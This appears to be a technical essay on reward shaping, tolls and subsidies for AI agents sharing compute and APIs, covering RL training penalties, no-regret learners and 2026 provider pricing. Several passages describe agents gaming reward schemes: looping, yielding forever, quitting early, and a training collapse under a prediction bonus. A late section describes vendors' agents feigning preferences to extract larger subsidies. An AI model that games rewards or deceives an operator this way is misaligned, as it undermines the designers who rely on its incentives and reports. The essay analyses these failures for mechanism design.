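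| Scheme | Score at A | Score at B | Advantage at A | Advantage at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 0.5 at A | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Bonus of 0.5 at B | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Charge of 0.005 at A | 0.995 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

The charge and the bonus train the model identically. Unfortunately, when the attempts differ only in the charge, a charge a hundred times smaller has the same effect, because dividing by σ removes the difference in size. A marginal-cost toll works because its size matches the delay that a request causes.

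The distortion can make a small penalty outweigh the one for a wrong answer. *ViRA* (2026) trains models that zoom into large images, with a small penalty for each extra zoom. If all 12 attempts in a group are correct and one receives an extra penalty, however small, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.32. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1. *ViRA* instead divides all advantages in a training batch by one common number, so a small penalty stays small relative to the one for a wrong answer.

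### Yielding forever and quitting early

Adding a constant to the reward at each step matters a great deal when the agent can end or prolong its task. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a job, which requires holding a GPU slot for five steps. The episode ends when the agent finishes, fails, gives up or reaches 100 steps. Another agent urgently needs the slot for the first two steps, so the designer wants the first agent to yield for those steps and then finish its job. The designer could give the first agent a bonus of 1 for each step it yields or charge it 1 for each step it holds the slot.

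| Behaviour | No extra term | Bonus for yielding | Charge for holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield for 2 steps, then finish | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Yield for 95 steps, then finish | 10 | 105 | 5 |
| Yield for 2 steps, then hold for 5 and fail | 0 | 2 | −5 |

In both schemes, a step of yielding is worth one point more than a step of holding. But an episode's score under the bonus equals its score under the charge plus the episode's length, so an agent trained with the bonus learns to yield for 95 steps, long after the urgent job has gone.

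The charge has the opposite fault. An agent that always finishes earns 5 points and has no reason to quit. But an untrained agent that finishes with probability p earns 10p − 5 points on average from trying. If p is below one half, this is negative, so the agent learns to quit immediately and gets no more practice at finishing.

Group normalisation doesn't help here, because attempts of different lengths collect different amounts of the constant.

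Researchers have known about both faults for a long time. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle went round in circles, because they had rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found the same problem in agents that learn by imitating an expert. Some imitation methods produce only positive rewards, which encourage agents to loop near the expert's path, while others produce only negative rewards, which encourage agents to end the episode.

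In a three-state example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, while the learner can also go back from the second state to the first. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, looping is worse than finishing only if the reward for the first step is below about 0.01. The learned reward for that step was about 0.3, so looping was better. Many of these methods implicitly assign a value of zero to everything after the episode ends, whereas their method learns a value for the finished state.

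The usual remedies for early quitting are a penalty for ending the episode or an "alive bonus" for each step it continues, as *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes. In the GPU example, an alive bonus of 1 per step would turn the charge into a bonus and bring back the endless yielding. A one-off penalty of 6 for giving up would make even a failed attempt, at −5, better than quitting, but the agent would then hold the slot for jobs it has no chance of finishing.

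A designer can check a training method for this kind of bias before using it. *DERAIL* (2020) offers two tests in which an agent can move between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. A method biased towards ending episodes early does well in the negative test and badly in the positive one, and a method biased towards prolonging them does the reverse.

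### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. With γ = 1, the terms cancel along any path, since each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the difference between the last and the first potential remains. An agent that returns to where it started has gained nothing from shaping.

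*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this result with a small example. Each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 with each state closer to the goal, the step back also loses 3 points, and the two steps together earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

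With discounting, individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is the same for every policy if the potential is bounded and the task never ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that in a finite episode, the guarantee can fail unless the potential of the last state is zero.

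In the GPU example, the designer could set the potential to 1 while the agent yields and to 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the agent gains a point when it starts yielding and loses it when it takes the slot. If time runs out while the agent is still yielding, the designer must take the point back. The agent then earns 10 points in total whether it yields for 2 steps or 95.

This removes the loop, but also any lasting reason to yield. Ng and colleagues designed their method to leave the best policy unchanged, and proved that any other added reward may change it unless the designer knows more about the task. With several agents, potential-based shaping also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, according to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Sending all requests to A would therefore still be an equilibrium in the two-endpoint pool. Such shaping can help agents learn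 faster, but it can't replace a toll.

To make agents take account of the delay they cause, the designer has to include that delay in the score itself. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step it waits and 4 points for each step the urgent job waits. Taking the slot at once makes the urgent job wait five steps and earns 10 − 20 = −10. Yielding for two steps earns 10 − 2 = 8, and yielding for 95 earns 10 − 95 = −85. The agent now has a reason to yield for exactly as long as yielding helps. The designer can then add potential-based shaping to speed up learning without changing which behavior scores best.

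A bonus that only resembles potential-based shaping can make training collapse. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and rewarded them at each step for improving their predictions of what they would see next. These bonuses totalled at most 0.1 points per episode, compared with 10 for completing the task. All 11 runs that kept the bonus under standard group normalisation collapsed, including some on a simulated shopping site. In the household runs, the agents ended up predicting what they would see almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

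The theorem's guarantee didn't hold because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions. Normalisation then caused most of the harm. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in their bonuses, so dividing by σ turned the bonus into a strong training signal. Even when the weight on the bonus was cut from 0.1 to 0.01, success still ended at about 1%. When Wang removed only the division by σ, success returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

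### Charging for tool calls and tokens

Language models trained without a penalty for using tools can badly overuse them. In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a translation tool up to twice per answer. When calls carried no penalty, the model soon used both on nearly every input, even in languages it already handled well.

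The simplest remedy is to subtract points for unnecessary calls, but the designer has to know how many are necessary. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales down part of the reward when a small model makes more calls than expected. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows a margin, so an agent can make six calls without penalty on a task that requires four. It also rewards the agent for completing all the required steps. Without a penalty, that reward would encourage extra calls, because each call is another chance to match a step. Both methods compare the agent's calls with a known solution, which an operator rarely has for real work.

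In *Translate-R1*, the training signal contained no label for how much each language needed translation. Jayarao and colleagues compared several ways of discouraging calls:

- a fixed charge for every call;
- OTC, a published method that gives a higher reward to correct answers that use fewer calls;
- a bonus for correct answers with fewer calls than the others in the group, balanced by a penalty for those with more;
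- the same bonus and penalty with a "gate", which applies them only if enough attempts without the tool are also correct.

The table gives the scores on question answering for three of them. The researchers grouped languages by their approximate number of speakers online.

| Scheme | Languages with many speakers online | Languages with few |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | 82.0 | 48.7 |
| OTC | 82.7 | 50.2 |
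| Gated bonus and penalty | 80.7 | 74.5 |

With the fixed charge or OTC, the model gained a point or two in languages where it hardly needed the translator and lost about 25 points where it did need it. A version trained without the translator scored 54.0 in the languages with few speakers online, so under these two schemes the model did no better there than if it had never had it. The bonus and penalty without the gate suppressed use of the translator in the same way.

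Jayarao and colleagues think the model gradually stops translating under the ungated schemes because of lucky guesses. If one attempt without the tool happens to be right, these schemes favour it over attempts that needed the tool. Suppose a model that can barely read a language has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, and makes eight attempts without the tool. At least one will be right 57% of the time, but at least four will be right only 0.5% of the time. A gate that opens only when four answers are correct would therefore almost never discourage translation for this language. For a language in which the model is right 90% of the time, the same gate would open in more than 99.9% of groups of eight attempts.

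At run time, a toll can cope with hidden need, because an agent pays it when the resource is worth the price. In theory, a fixed charge in training should work the same way, with the model calling the tool whenever the gain in expected score exceeds the charge. Instead, every penalty strength tested led to the same low level of tool use. Group normalisation could produce this pattern, although Jayarao and colleagues attribute it to the lucky guesses.

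The timing of a penalty also matters. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong tool penalties early in training may discourage a model from exploring its tools, so it learns to avoid them rather than learning when they help. The GPU agent's early quitting is a similar problem. The paper also cites work which found that simple penalties for long answers can make training unstable. A cautious designer could let the agent learn to use a tool before introducing the penalty.

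The gate needs many attempts at the same task and a way to score them, which are normal in training but rare in deployment. It kept the full score of the model with free calls, but at 66% of that model's cost, so it reduced tool use by much less than a strict quota could.

### Learning the incentives themselves

The designer can also train a separate planner to set the payments. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, did this for pairs of simple learners, each with one number that set its chance of cooperating. The planner could add or subtract up to 3 points per player in each round. It chose the payments by predicting how they would change the learners' next update.

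The experiments used three standard games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the other cooperates, and in Stag Hunt only if the other defects. The table shows how often both players cooperated after 4,000 rounds. The column on switching off gives the result after another 4,000 rounds without the planner.

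| Game | No planner | Planner | Planner switched off | Planner that can only redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 91.4% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 98.9% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 69.2% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, because each method required fewer points at the stage when the planner used it. At first each player cooperated 25% of the time, so rewarding every cooperator with one point required an average of 0.25 points per player, while punishing every defector by one point required 0.75. Once 95% cooperate, rewards require 0.95 points per player and punishments require 0.05. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci make the same argument when they point out that a threat takes few resources when people obey it.

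An operator can't make the same switch in a congestion game. Even the best split of the two-endpoint pool sends half the requests to A, so many agents would still pay a toll there, and it couldn't work mainly as a threat.

After the payments stopped, cooperation survived only in Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium without payments. The best division of the pool is not an equilibrium without them, so agents that keep learning would drift back to A if the payments stopped. Agents whose training has ended would not drift back, although a vendor could still retrain them.

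The learners in these experiments were identical, and Baumann and colleagues gave the planner exact knowledge of how each learner's behaviour affected its expected score. When the planner had to estimate this from play, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points.

Agents can also learn to reward one another without a planner. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each agent learns a function that assigns rewards to the others based on what they do. The definition allows any real number, so the rewards could be negative and act as penalties. The agent adjusts the function according to how the rewards change the others' learning and how that affects its own score. This makes the method less suitable for an operator, because an agent with a lot to gain from an empty queue could learn to reward others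 for staying away even when their jobs matter more.

In traffic, the planner can learn while the travellers simply respond. The method described earlier from *Follower Agnostic Methods for Stackelberg Games* works this way and allows both tolls and subsidies.

More recent work applies learned cooperation to language models. In Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, several models work on a task in turn, each seeing earlier answers. Training gives each model

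Each agent's reward is a bonus for the quality of its own answer plus a share of the final score, minus the cost of its own answer and, if the team fails, a penalty.

The cost can be the number of tokens and may differ between models. Every team member gets the same penalty, whoever caused the failure. Liang and colleagues prove that if the bonus, the share and the penalty are all large enough, the team succeeds in the only equilibrium. For three models, the team's shared total has to grow by more than three times the highest marginal cost of quality. The designer therefore needs to know how high that cost could be, much as an operator needs to know the lowest sensitivity to set large tolls.

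Under the theorem, every model also contributes, but this follows partly from an assumption that no model's answer is ever worthless. In tests on coding, mathematics, factual questions and summaries, the trained teams did better than single models and other methods of cooperation. Their training combined rewards and penalties, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two was responsible for the better results.

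None of the training studies discussed here compares a reward with an equal penalty for agents that differ in ways the designer can't see. *Translate-R1* comes closest, because it compares OTC, which rewards low use, with a fixed charge, which penalises use. The two did about equally badly when need was hidden. But the hidden differences were between inputs to one model, not between agents, and the schemes differ in more than whether they reward or penalise.

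The GPU example suggests that a proper comparison might find different problems with the charge and the bonus. Suppose some jobs need the slot for five steps and others for 20, all earn 10 points, and the designer can't tell them apart. With the charge of 1 point per step of holding the slot, a long job earns 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent learns to abandon long jobs even when no other agent wants the slot. With the bonus for yielding, the agent finishes both kinds but waits 95 steps before a short job and 80 before a long one. If the designer fixed the number of steps in every episode, the charge and the bonus would again give the agent the same incentives, whatever the mix of jobs.

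## Adjusting payments while learning the agents' types

The theorems on unknown sensitivity assume that an operator sets its tolls or subsidies only once. In practice, the operator sees how the load responds to each price change, so it can correct a payment that moved too many agents or too few. Whether this makes subsidies as reliable as tolls depends mainly on how long the agents stay the same and whether they know that the operator is learning from them.

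### Tolls that follow the traffic

The simplest adjustment is to charge the marginal-cost toll at the current load and update it as agents move. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* studies this rule for a road planner who can count the drivers on each street but can't tell them apart and doesn't know how much delay each will accept before staying home. Sandholm proves that traffic reaches the efficient pattern from any starting point, as long as drivers tend to move towards options that currently serve them better. This works because, with these tolls, a driver gains from switching only if the switch also makes drivers as a whole better off.

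For example, suppose the operator charges a toll of x on the single resource whose delay equals its load, x. The load settles at 1/3 if the agents' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and at 1/2 if they are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each is the best load for its population, and the operator does not need to know the range of values to reach it. Once the load settles, the operator can freeze the toll, and Sandholm shows that traffic still returns to the efficient pattern after a disturbance.

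*Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) extends the result to agents who also choose when to travel. Without tolls, these agents may never settle. The tolls make them settle at the efficient pattern if each agent's payoff is the sum of a part that the planner knows and a private part that depends only on the agent's own choice. The known parts, added up over all agents, must also form a concave function, which Sandholm verifies for models of roads, computer networks and pollution. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) considers agents whose choices are partly random.

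This model covers an unknown need, which adds a private amount to the value of an option, but not an unknown sensitivity, which multiplies the toll. If every agent in the two-endpoint pool has s = 2, a toll of f at A leaves a third of the requests there, however often the operator updates the toll. The operator has to change the rule to charge 0.5f.

Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, allows drivers to value time differently. The paper assumes that the planner knows these values and how many drivers have each, but sees only the total traffic on each road. This is a problem because the planner wants to minimise delay weighted by each driver's value of time, so the right toll depends on who is on the road.

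Fujishima's example has two roads, each with a delay equal to its load. Half the drivers are patient and value a unit of time at 0.5, and the other half are impatient and value it at 1.5. Without tolls, the roads carry equal loads, and the delay weighted by drivers' values of time is 0.5. The best division puts all the patient drivers and a sixth of the impatient ones on one road, which lowers the weighted delay to about 0.48.

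Even a planner who could see every driver's type might fail to reach this division. If both roads carry the same mix of drivers, the exact marginal-cost tolls are equal, so nobody has a reason to move. Fujishima's planner instead sets each road's toll as if the road already had its mix of drivers from the best division. The tolls are then about 0.64 times the load on one road and 1.5 times the load on the other, which separates the two groups. Fujishima proves that traffic always reaches the best division under these tolls, but only for two groups, two separate roads, linear delays and one particular model of how drivers adjust.

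An operator can also adjust subsidies based on total loads. Fujishima cites a 2016 paper by Morimoto, Kanazawa and Ushio that does this for mixed populations.

### Correcting a payment round by round

When the operator doesn't know the agents' sensitivity, it can estimate it from how they split between endpoints A and B. Suppose all agents in the two-endpoint pool have the same unknown sensitivity s. Under a subsidy of σ at B, the share at A is f = 1 − sσ, so s = (1 − f)/σ. Under a toll of κf at A, the share is f = 1/(1 + sκ), so s = (1 − f)/(κf). After each round, the operator calculates s and sets the payment that would produce an even split, using σ = 1/(2s) for the subsidy or κ = 1/s for the toll.

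In the table, all agents have s = 0.5 for two rounds, and a population with s = 2 then replaces them.

| Round | s | Subsidy at B | Share at A | Toll at A | Share at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | f | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2f | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 2f | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5f | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5f | 0.50 |

While the population stays fixed, the subsidy, like the toll, needs one correction. Mixed populations can take slightly longer. If 70% of the agents have s = 0.5 and 30% have s = 2, the same rule moves the subsidy from 0.4 to 0.67 and then to 1, which splits the requests evenly in the third round. The range of plausible sensitivities hardly matters here, because the operator no longer has to choose a single payment to cover the whole range.

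The change in round 3 affects the subsidy more than the toll. Under the subsidy, every request goes to B, so total delay is as high as with no scheme, and the operator pays one credit for each request. Because A is empty, the operator learns only that s is at least 1, so the next correction is too small. Under the toll, some agents stay at A, and the operator can immediately infer the new sensitivity from their number.

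Frequent corrections can be worse than none. If the population switches between s = 0.5 and s = 2 every round, each correction suits the agents that have just left.

| Payment | Average total delay if the operator corrects it every round | If the operator leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy, starting at 0.4 | 0.906 | 0.840 |
| Toll, starting at f | 0.840 | 0.778 |

An operator can avoid this by averaging over many rounds before changing a payment. If the population follows a schedule, such as one vendor's agents by day and another's by night, the operator can learn a separate payment for each period. If the population changes unpredictably and faster than the operator can measure it, the operator must again choose a single payment to cover all plausible sensitivities, and large tolls have the better guarantee.

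### Paying agents that learn from experience

The strongest theoretical case for subsidies comes from research on agents that learn over many rounds. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the single option that turned out best, given what the other agents did and what the operator paid. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For common learning algorithms, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T. After 10,000 rounds it is about 100, or 0.01 per round.

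*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches such agents play the same game repeatedly and can pay them but not charge them. The mediator knows the game, including the agents' payoffs, and wants to move the agents from a bad equilibrium to a better one.

Suppose two jobs of equal size share the two-endpoint pool. A job alone at A waits 0.5, two jobs at A wait 1 each, and a job at B always waits 1. Having both jobs at A is an equilibrium because neither gains by moving to B. Having one job at each endpoint is also an equilibrium, since the job at B would still wait 1 if it moved to A, and it lowers the average delay from 1 to 0.75. The operator assigns the first agent to A and the second to B. The table shows the second agent's earnings if s = 1, counting 1 minus its delay.

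| | First agent at A | First agent at B |
|---|---|---|
| Second agent chooses A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second agent chooses B, before payment | 0 | 0 |
| Payment for choosing B | α | 1 + α |

The second agent gets a small bonus α for choosing B when the first agent complies, which breaks the tie, and a larger payment when the first agent doesn't, which protects the second agent from losing out. Choosing B is therefore better for the second agent by at least α, whatever the first agent does. The first agent gets the same kind of payments for choosing A.

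Each departure from an assignment adds at least α to the agent's regret, so a limit on total regret also limits the number of departures. The operator makes the large payment only when someone departs, so those payments are limited too. A smaller α reduces the regular bonus, but agents then take longer to learn to comply. The best compromise is to set α proportional to T^(−1/4). The average payment then shrinks at the same rate, while the total grows in proportion to T^(3/4).

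The table applies the bound proved by Zhang and colleagues to two agents with regret of at most √T.

| Rounds | Highest average payment per agent | Highest total per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

All payments are in units of the gap between an agent's best and worst possible payoff. The bounds are loose, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants. But they prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every game. In their counterexample, agents can stay at the bad equilibrium unless the payments make it unattractive, which costs the mediator more than half a unit each round. A fixed budget eventually runs out, and the agents can then return to the bad equilibrium for good.

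The method's vanishing payments can help an operator choose between equilibria, but they can't replace a toll that corrects selfish crowding, because the target must already be an equilibrium without payments. With ten equal jobs instead of two, the best division puts five at each endpoint. A job at B waits 1 but would wait only 0.6 if it moved to A, so the operator must pay each agent at B at least 0.4/s in every round. If the payments shrank towards zero, these agents would move to A. With very many small jobs, the necessary payment is 0.5/s, the same as for the ordinary subsidy.

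### How payments reveal preferences

An operator usually doesn't know the agents' payoffs either. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn them from the agents' choices. For a single agent with two options, the operator starts by offering a payment of 1 for each option. After each round, it lowers the payment for the option the agent chose and raises the other by the same amount.

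If A saves an agent 0.5 units of delay and the agent has s = 2, the agent will choose B only if B pays at least 0.25 more than A.

| Round | Payment at A | Payment at B | Extra payment at B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 | A |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.30 | B |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 | A |
| 6 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.30 | B |

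The extra payment keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.3, so its average approaches 0.25. Since the operator knows A saves 0.5 units of delay, it can calculate s = 0.5/0.25 = 2.

This agent responds to each price immediately, so the operator could also have raised the payment until the agent switched. This simpler method can fail with learning agents, because past payments still influence their choices. An agent that has done well so far can make poor choices for a long time before it has any regret. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this problem by using the average payment over all rounds. The operator and the agent in effect play a zero-sum game, in which the operator tries to keep the agent's earnings low. When two no-regret learners play such a game, their average choices approach an equilibrium. In this game, the only equilibrium payments are those that make the agent indifferent between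 its options.

When there are several agents, the operator learns about one at a time and pays the others enough to keep their choices fixed. It also signals to each agent which part of the experiment is under way, because the agents' regret has to stay low within each part separately. Otherwise, what an agent learned in one part could distort its choices in the next.

The average payment doesn't shrink during this phase. Zhang and colleagues show in an appendix that the lowest possible cost of learning a game is roughly proportional to the number of rounds that learning takes. Afterwards, their operator maximises its own benefit minus what it pays, so it can keep paying as long as the payments are worthwhile. Its average result approaches the best possible against such agents, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4).

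This version does apply to congestion. If many small agents with s = 1 share the two-endpoint pool and the operator counts each credit it spends as one unit of delay, the operator does best by permanently paying 0.25 at B, as in Maillé and Stier-Moses's rebate model with w = 2. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the operator can stop paying entirely only at correlated equilibria, which are outcomes where agents may follow private recommendations and none would want to deviate without payments. The even split isn't a correlated equilibrium with many small agents.

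### When the operator sees only outcomes

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the number of rounds needed and extends the method to games with several moves in sequence, such as agents that call one tool after another. The mediator sees only what actually happened, not what an agent would have done at a step it never reached.

The operator looks for the payment at which an agent becomes willing to take an option, and tests two payments at a time. In the example above, the threshold for B is 0.25, but the operator knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, so it tests 0.25 and 0.75. Each test takes 256 rounds if the agent's regret over T rounds is at most √T. At 0.25 the agent is indifferent and may choose B about half the time, so that test is inconclusive. At 0.75 it chooses B nearly always, so the threshold can't be much above 0.75. At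 least one of the two payments is always far enough from the threshold to give a clear result, and each pair of tests narrows the range by at least a sixth. But the tests get longer as the range shrinks, and each takes 25,600 rounds when the range is 0.1 wide.

Leaving out constant factors, the number of rounds needed to learn a whole one-step game is at most

M × n³/ε²,

where n is the number of agents, ε is the permitted error and M is the number of possible combinations of choices. For ten agents with two options each, M is 1,024, so an error of 0.1 requires about 100 million rounds. For twenty agents, it requires more than 800 billion. Any method needs a number of rounds that grows almost in proportion to M, because the agents' payoffs could in principle differ for every combination.

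An operator of a congested pool can avoid most of this work if the cost formula is correct and the operator knows the delays. Each agent then has only one unknown number, its sensitivity. The operator can test each agent separately, so the number of tests grows with the number of agents instead of the number of combinations.

After learning the payoffs, the mediator of Yorulmaz and Başar recommends choices and pays agents for following them. It keeps testing on a shrinking share of rounds, about 1% of the first 100 million. The average payment falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, so it only halves when T becomes 256 times larger. The largest payment the mediator may have to offer grows with T. With two agents and 100 million rounds, it is 160 times the gap between an agent's best and worst payoff. Zhang and colleagues had already proved that no fixed cap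 on payments works for all games with several moves when the mediator sees only outcomes, because the mediator would have to pay for good choices at steps that agents rarely reach, and rare payments must be large to have any effect.

In simulations of a coordination game and a simplified form of poker, agents running an algorithm designed to have low regret soon followed the recommendations, and the average payments fell. The target equilibrium again needed no lasting payments.

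### Why the payments are never negative

All three papers on no-regret learners assume that the operator can pay agents but not charge them, though their methods don't depend on this. In the learning example, subtracting 1 from both payments wouldn't change any choices, and the operator would charge as much for one option as it paid for the other. In the example with two jobs, it could charge agents for departing from their assignments instead of paying them to comply. Once they complied, nobody would pay anything, so the operator would save even the small bonus. The papers therefore show that subsidies are often sufficient, not that they are better than tolls. The practical advantage of never charging agents is that the payments give them no reason to leave.

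These results are consistent with Theorem 3, which limits what subsidies can achieve when sensitivities are unknown. The theorem covers only local subsidies that the operator fixes in advance and offers to everyone. The learning schemes instead pay particular agents for their observed choices, and the payments change over time and may depend on what the other agents did.

Paying agents individually removes the difficulty in the two-endpoint pool. Suppose the operator has learned that one vendor's agents have s = 0.5 and another's have s = 2. It can pay the first vendor 1 credit per request at B and the second 0.25. For both, a request at B then costs 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so requests split evenly whichever vendor's agents are active. This also works when the population changes between rounds, provided the operator recognises each vendor. However, it gives both vendors a reason to seem less sensitive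 than they are, or to send their requests through whichever account earns more.

### Language models as learners

None of the three papers tested language models, and a model doesn't automatically learn from one call to the next. Unless its software gives it a record of past delays and payments, it will respond to the same prompt in the same way every time. If that response is poor, its regret grows in proportion to the number of requests. Even with a record, a model may not learn. In the bidding experiment with Gemini Pro, repeated play led to the equilibrium under one instruction and to unstable behaviour under another.

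An agent that doesn't learn is easier to measure, because past payments can't distort its choices. The operator can raise a price until the agent switches, as in the measurement protocol described earlier. But the operator can't expect the agent to respond to smaller and smaller bonuses. The bound for two agents and 100 million rounds requires a bonus of about 0.03. In the shopping experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 usually failed to choose a product that was 1% cheaper. If an agent keeps overlooking small differences, the operator must permanently pay a larger bonus, so its total cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

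The vendor may do the learning, by changing its prompts or routing code when costs rise. Each cost review then counts as one round, so a vendor that reviews its costs monthly goes through 12 rounds a year, far too few for any of these bounds to be useful.

Replacing agents also keeps the average payment from shrinking to zero. Suppose each agent works for L rounds and its successor starts without its experience. Each agent has total regret of about √L, so average regret per round stays near 1/√L however long the scheme runs. The best bonus then stays at about L^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for agents that last 10,000 rounds, before constant factors. To let the bonus keep falling, the vendor could pass each agent's record on to its successor.

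The most serious problem is a vendor that anticipates the scheme. For example, the earlier agent that needs an extra 0.25 to choose B could behave as if it needed 1. The operator's learning method would then raise the extra payment until it averaged 1, while the agent alternated between A and B. An honest agent would also alternate, but its extra payment would average 0.25. In this example, a request at A is worth 0.25 to the agent, and one at B is worth nothing before payments.

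| Behaviour | Earns at A | Earns at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 + 0.875 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Acts as if it needed 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

Apart from a small loss while the payment rises, the agent loses nothing by pretending. When the operator later sets a lasting subsidy, the agent receives 1 credit per request at B instead of 0.25. The theorems rule this out only by assuming that agents are no-regret learners. The pretending agent isn't one, because at the inflated payments it would have earned more by always choosing B. But regret is calculated with the payments held fixed, and a vendor with foresight knows that they would have fallen if its agent had always chosen B.

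Vendors can also manipulate an adjustable toll by acting more sensitive than they are, so that the operator lowers it. They can gain less this way than by manipulating a subsidy, because a toll can't fall below zero, while a subsidy can rise to the operator's limit. The operator can remove the incentive to pretend by basing each vendor's payment on the other vendors' behaviour, much as a Groves payment depends on the others' reports. This works only if the vendors resemble one another, and it fails if one company secretly controls several of them.

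## Choosing, running and checking a scheme on shared compute and APIs

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek already ration access to their models with tolls, subsidies and quotas, though they rarely use those names. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Supply did not keep up. Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. That is about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud providers usually manage.

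### How providers ration capacity in 2026

The basic instrument is a quota. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets limits on requests and tokens per minute, plus a monthly spending cap that starts at $500. The limits apply to a whole organisation, so splitting traffic among many keys doesn't raise them. The allowance refills continuously instead of resetting at fixed times, so refused agents are less likely to all return in the same second. Text read from a cache doesn't count towards most input limits, so an organisation that reads 80% of its input from a cache can send five times as much.

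Providers also charge different prices for different speeds. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Batch and Flex service cost half as much, and Fast mode costs twice as much. Google charges half its standard price for Flex requests, which it aims to finish within 1 to 15 minutes, and 75–100% extra for Priority requests.

These prices don't change with load, so they work like the fixed tolls and subsidies that guarantee little when sensitivities vary. The quotas limit the damage when too many customers choose the same tier, but congestion in one tier can still spread to another. OpenAI's *Flex processing* explains that Flex requests may fail, without charge, when resources are short, and suggests retrying them at the standard price if the customer can't wait. Customers who do so may add to the standard tier's load just when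 capacity is scarce. Google's Priority tier can also add to the standard tier's load, because requests above a customer's limit drop to that tier instead of failing, according to Google's *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*.

DeepSeek has tried both a discount and a peak charge. In February 2025 it halved the price of its V3 model between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Offers Steep Off-Peak Discounts to Spread Out Demand*. In August 2026 it introduced a peak price more than four times the existing price, with off-peak use at half the peak price, according to Fortune (2026). Off-peak use costs half as much as peak use under both schemes, but customers who moved to off-peak hours saved money under the first and pay more than twice the old price under the second. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the peak price applies for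 only seven hours each weekday, and DeepSeek also caps the number of simultaneous requests.

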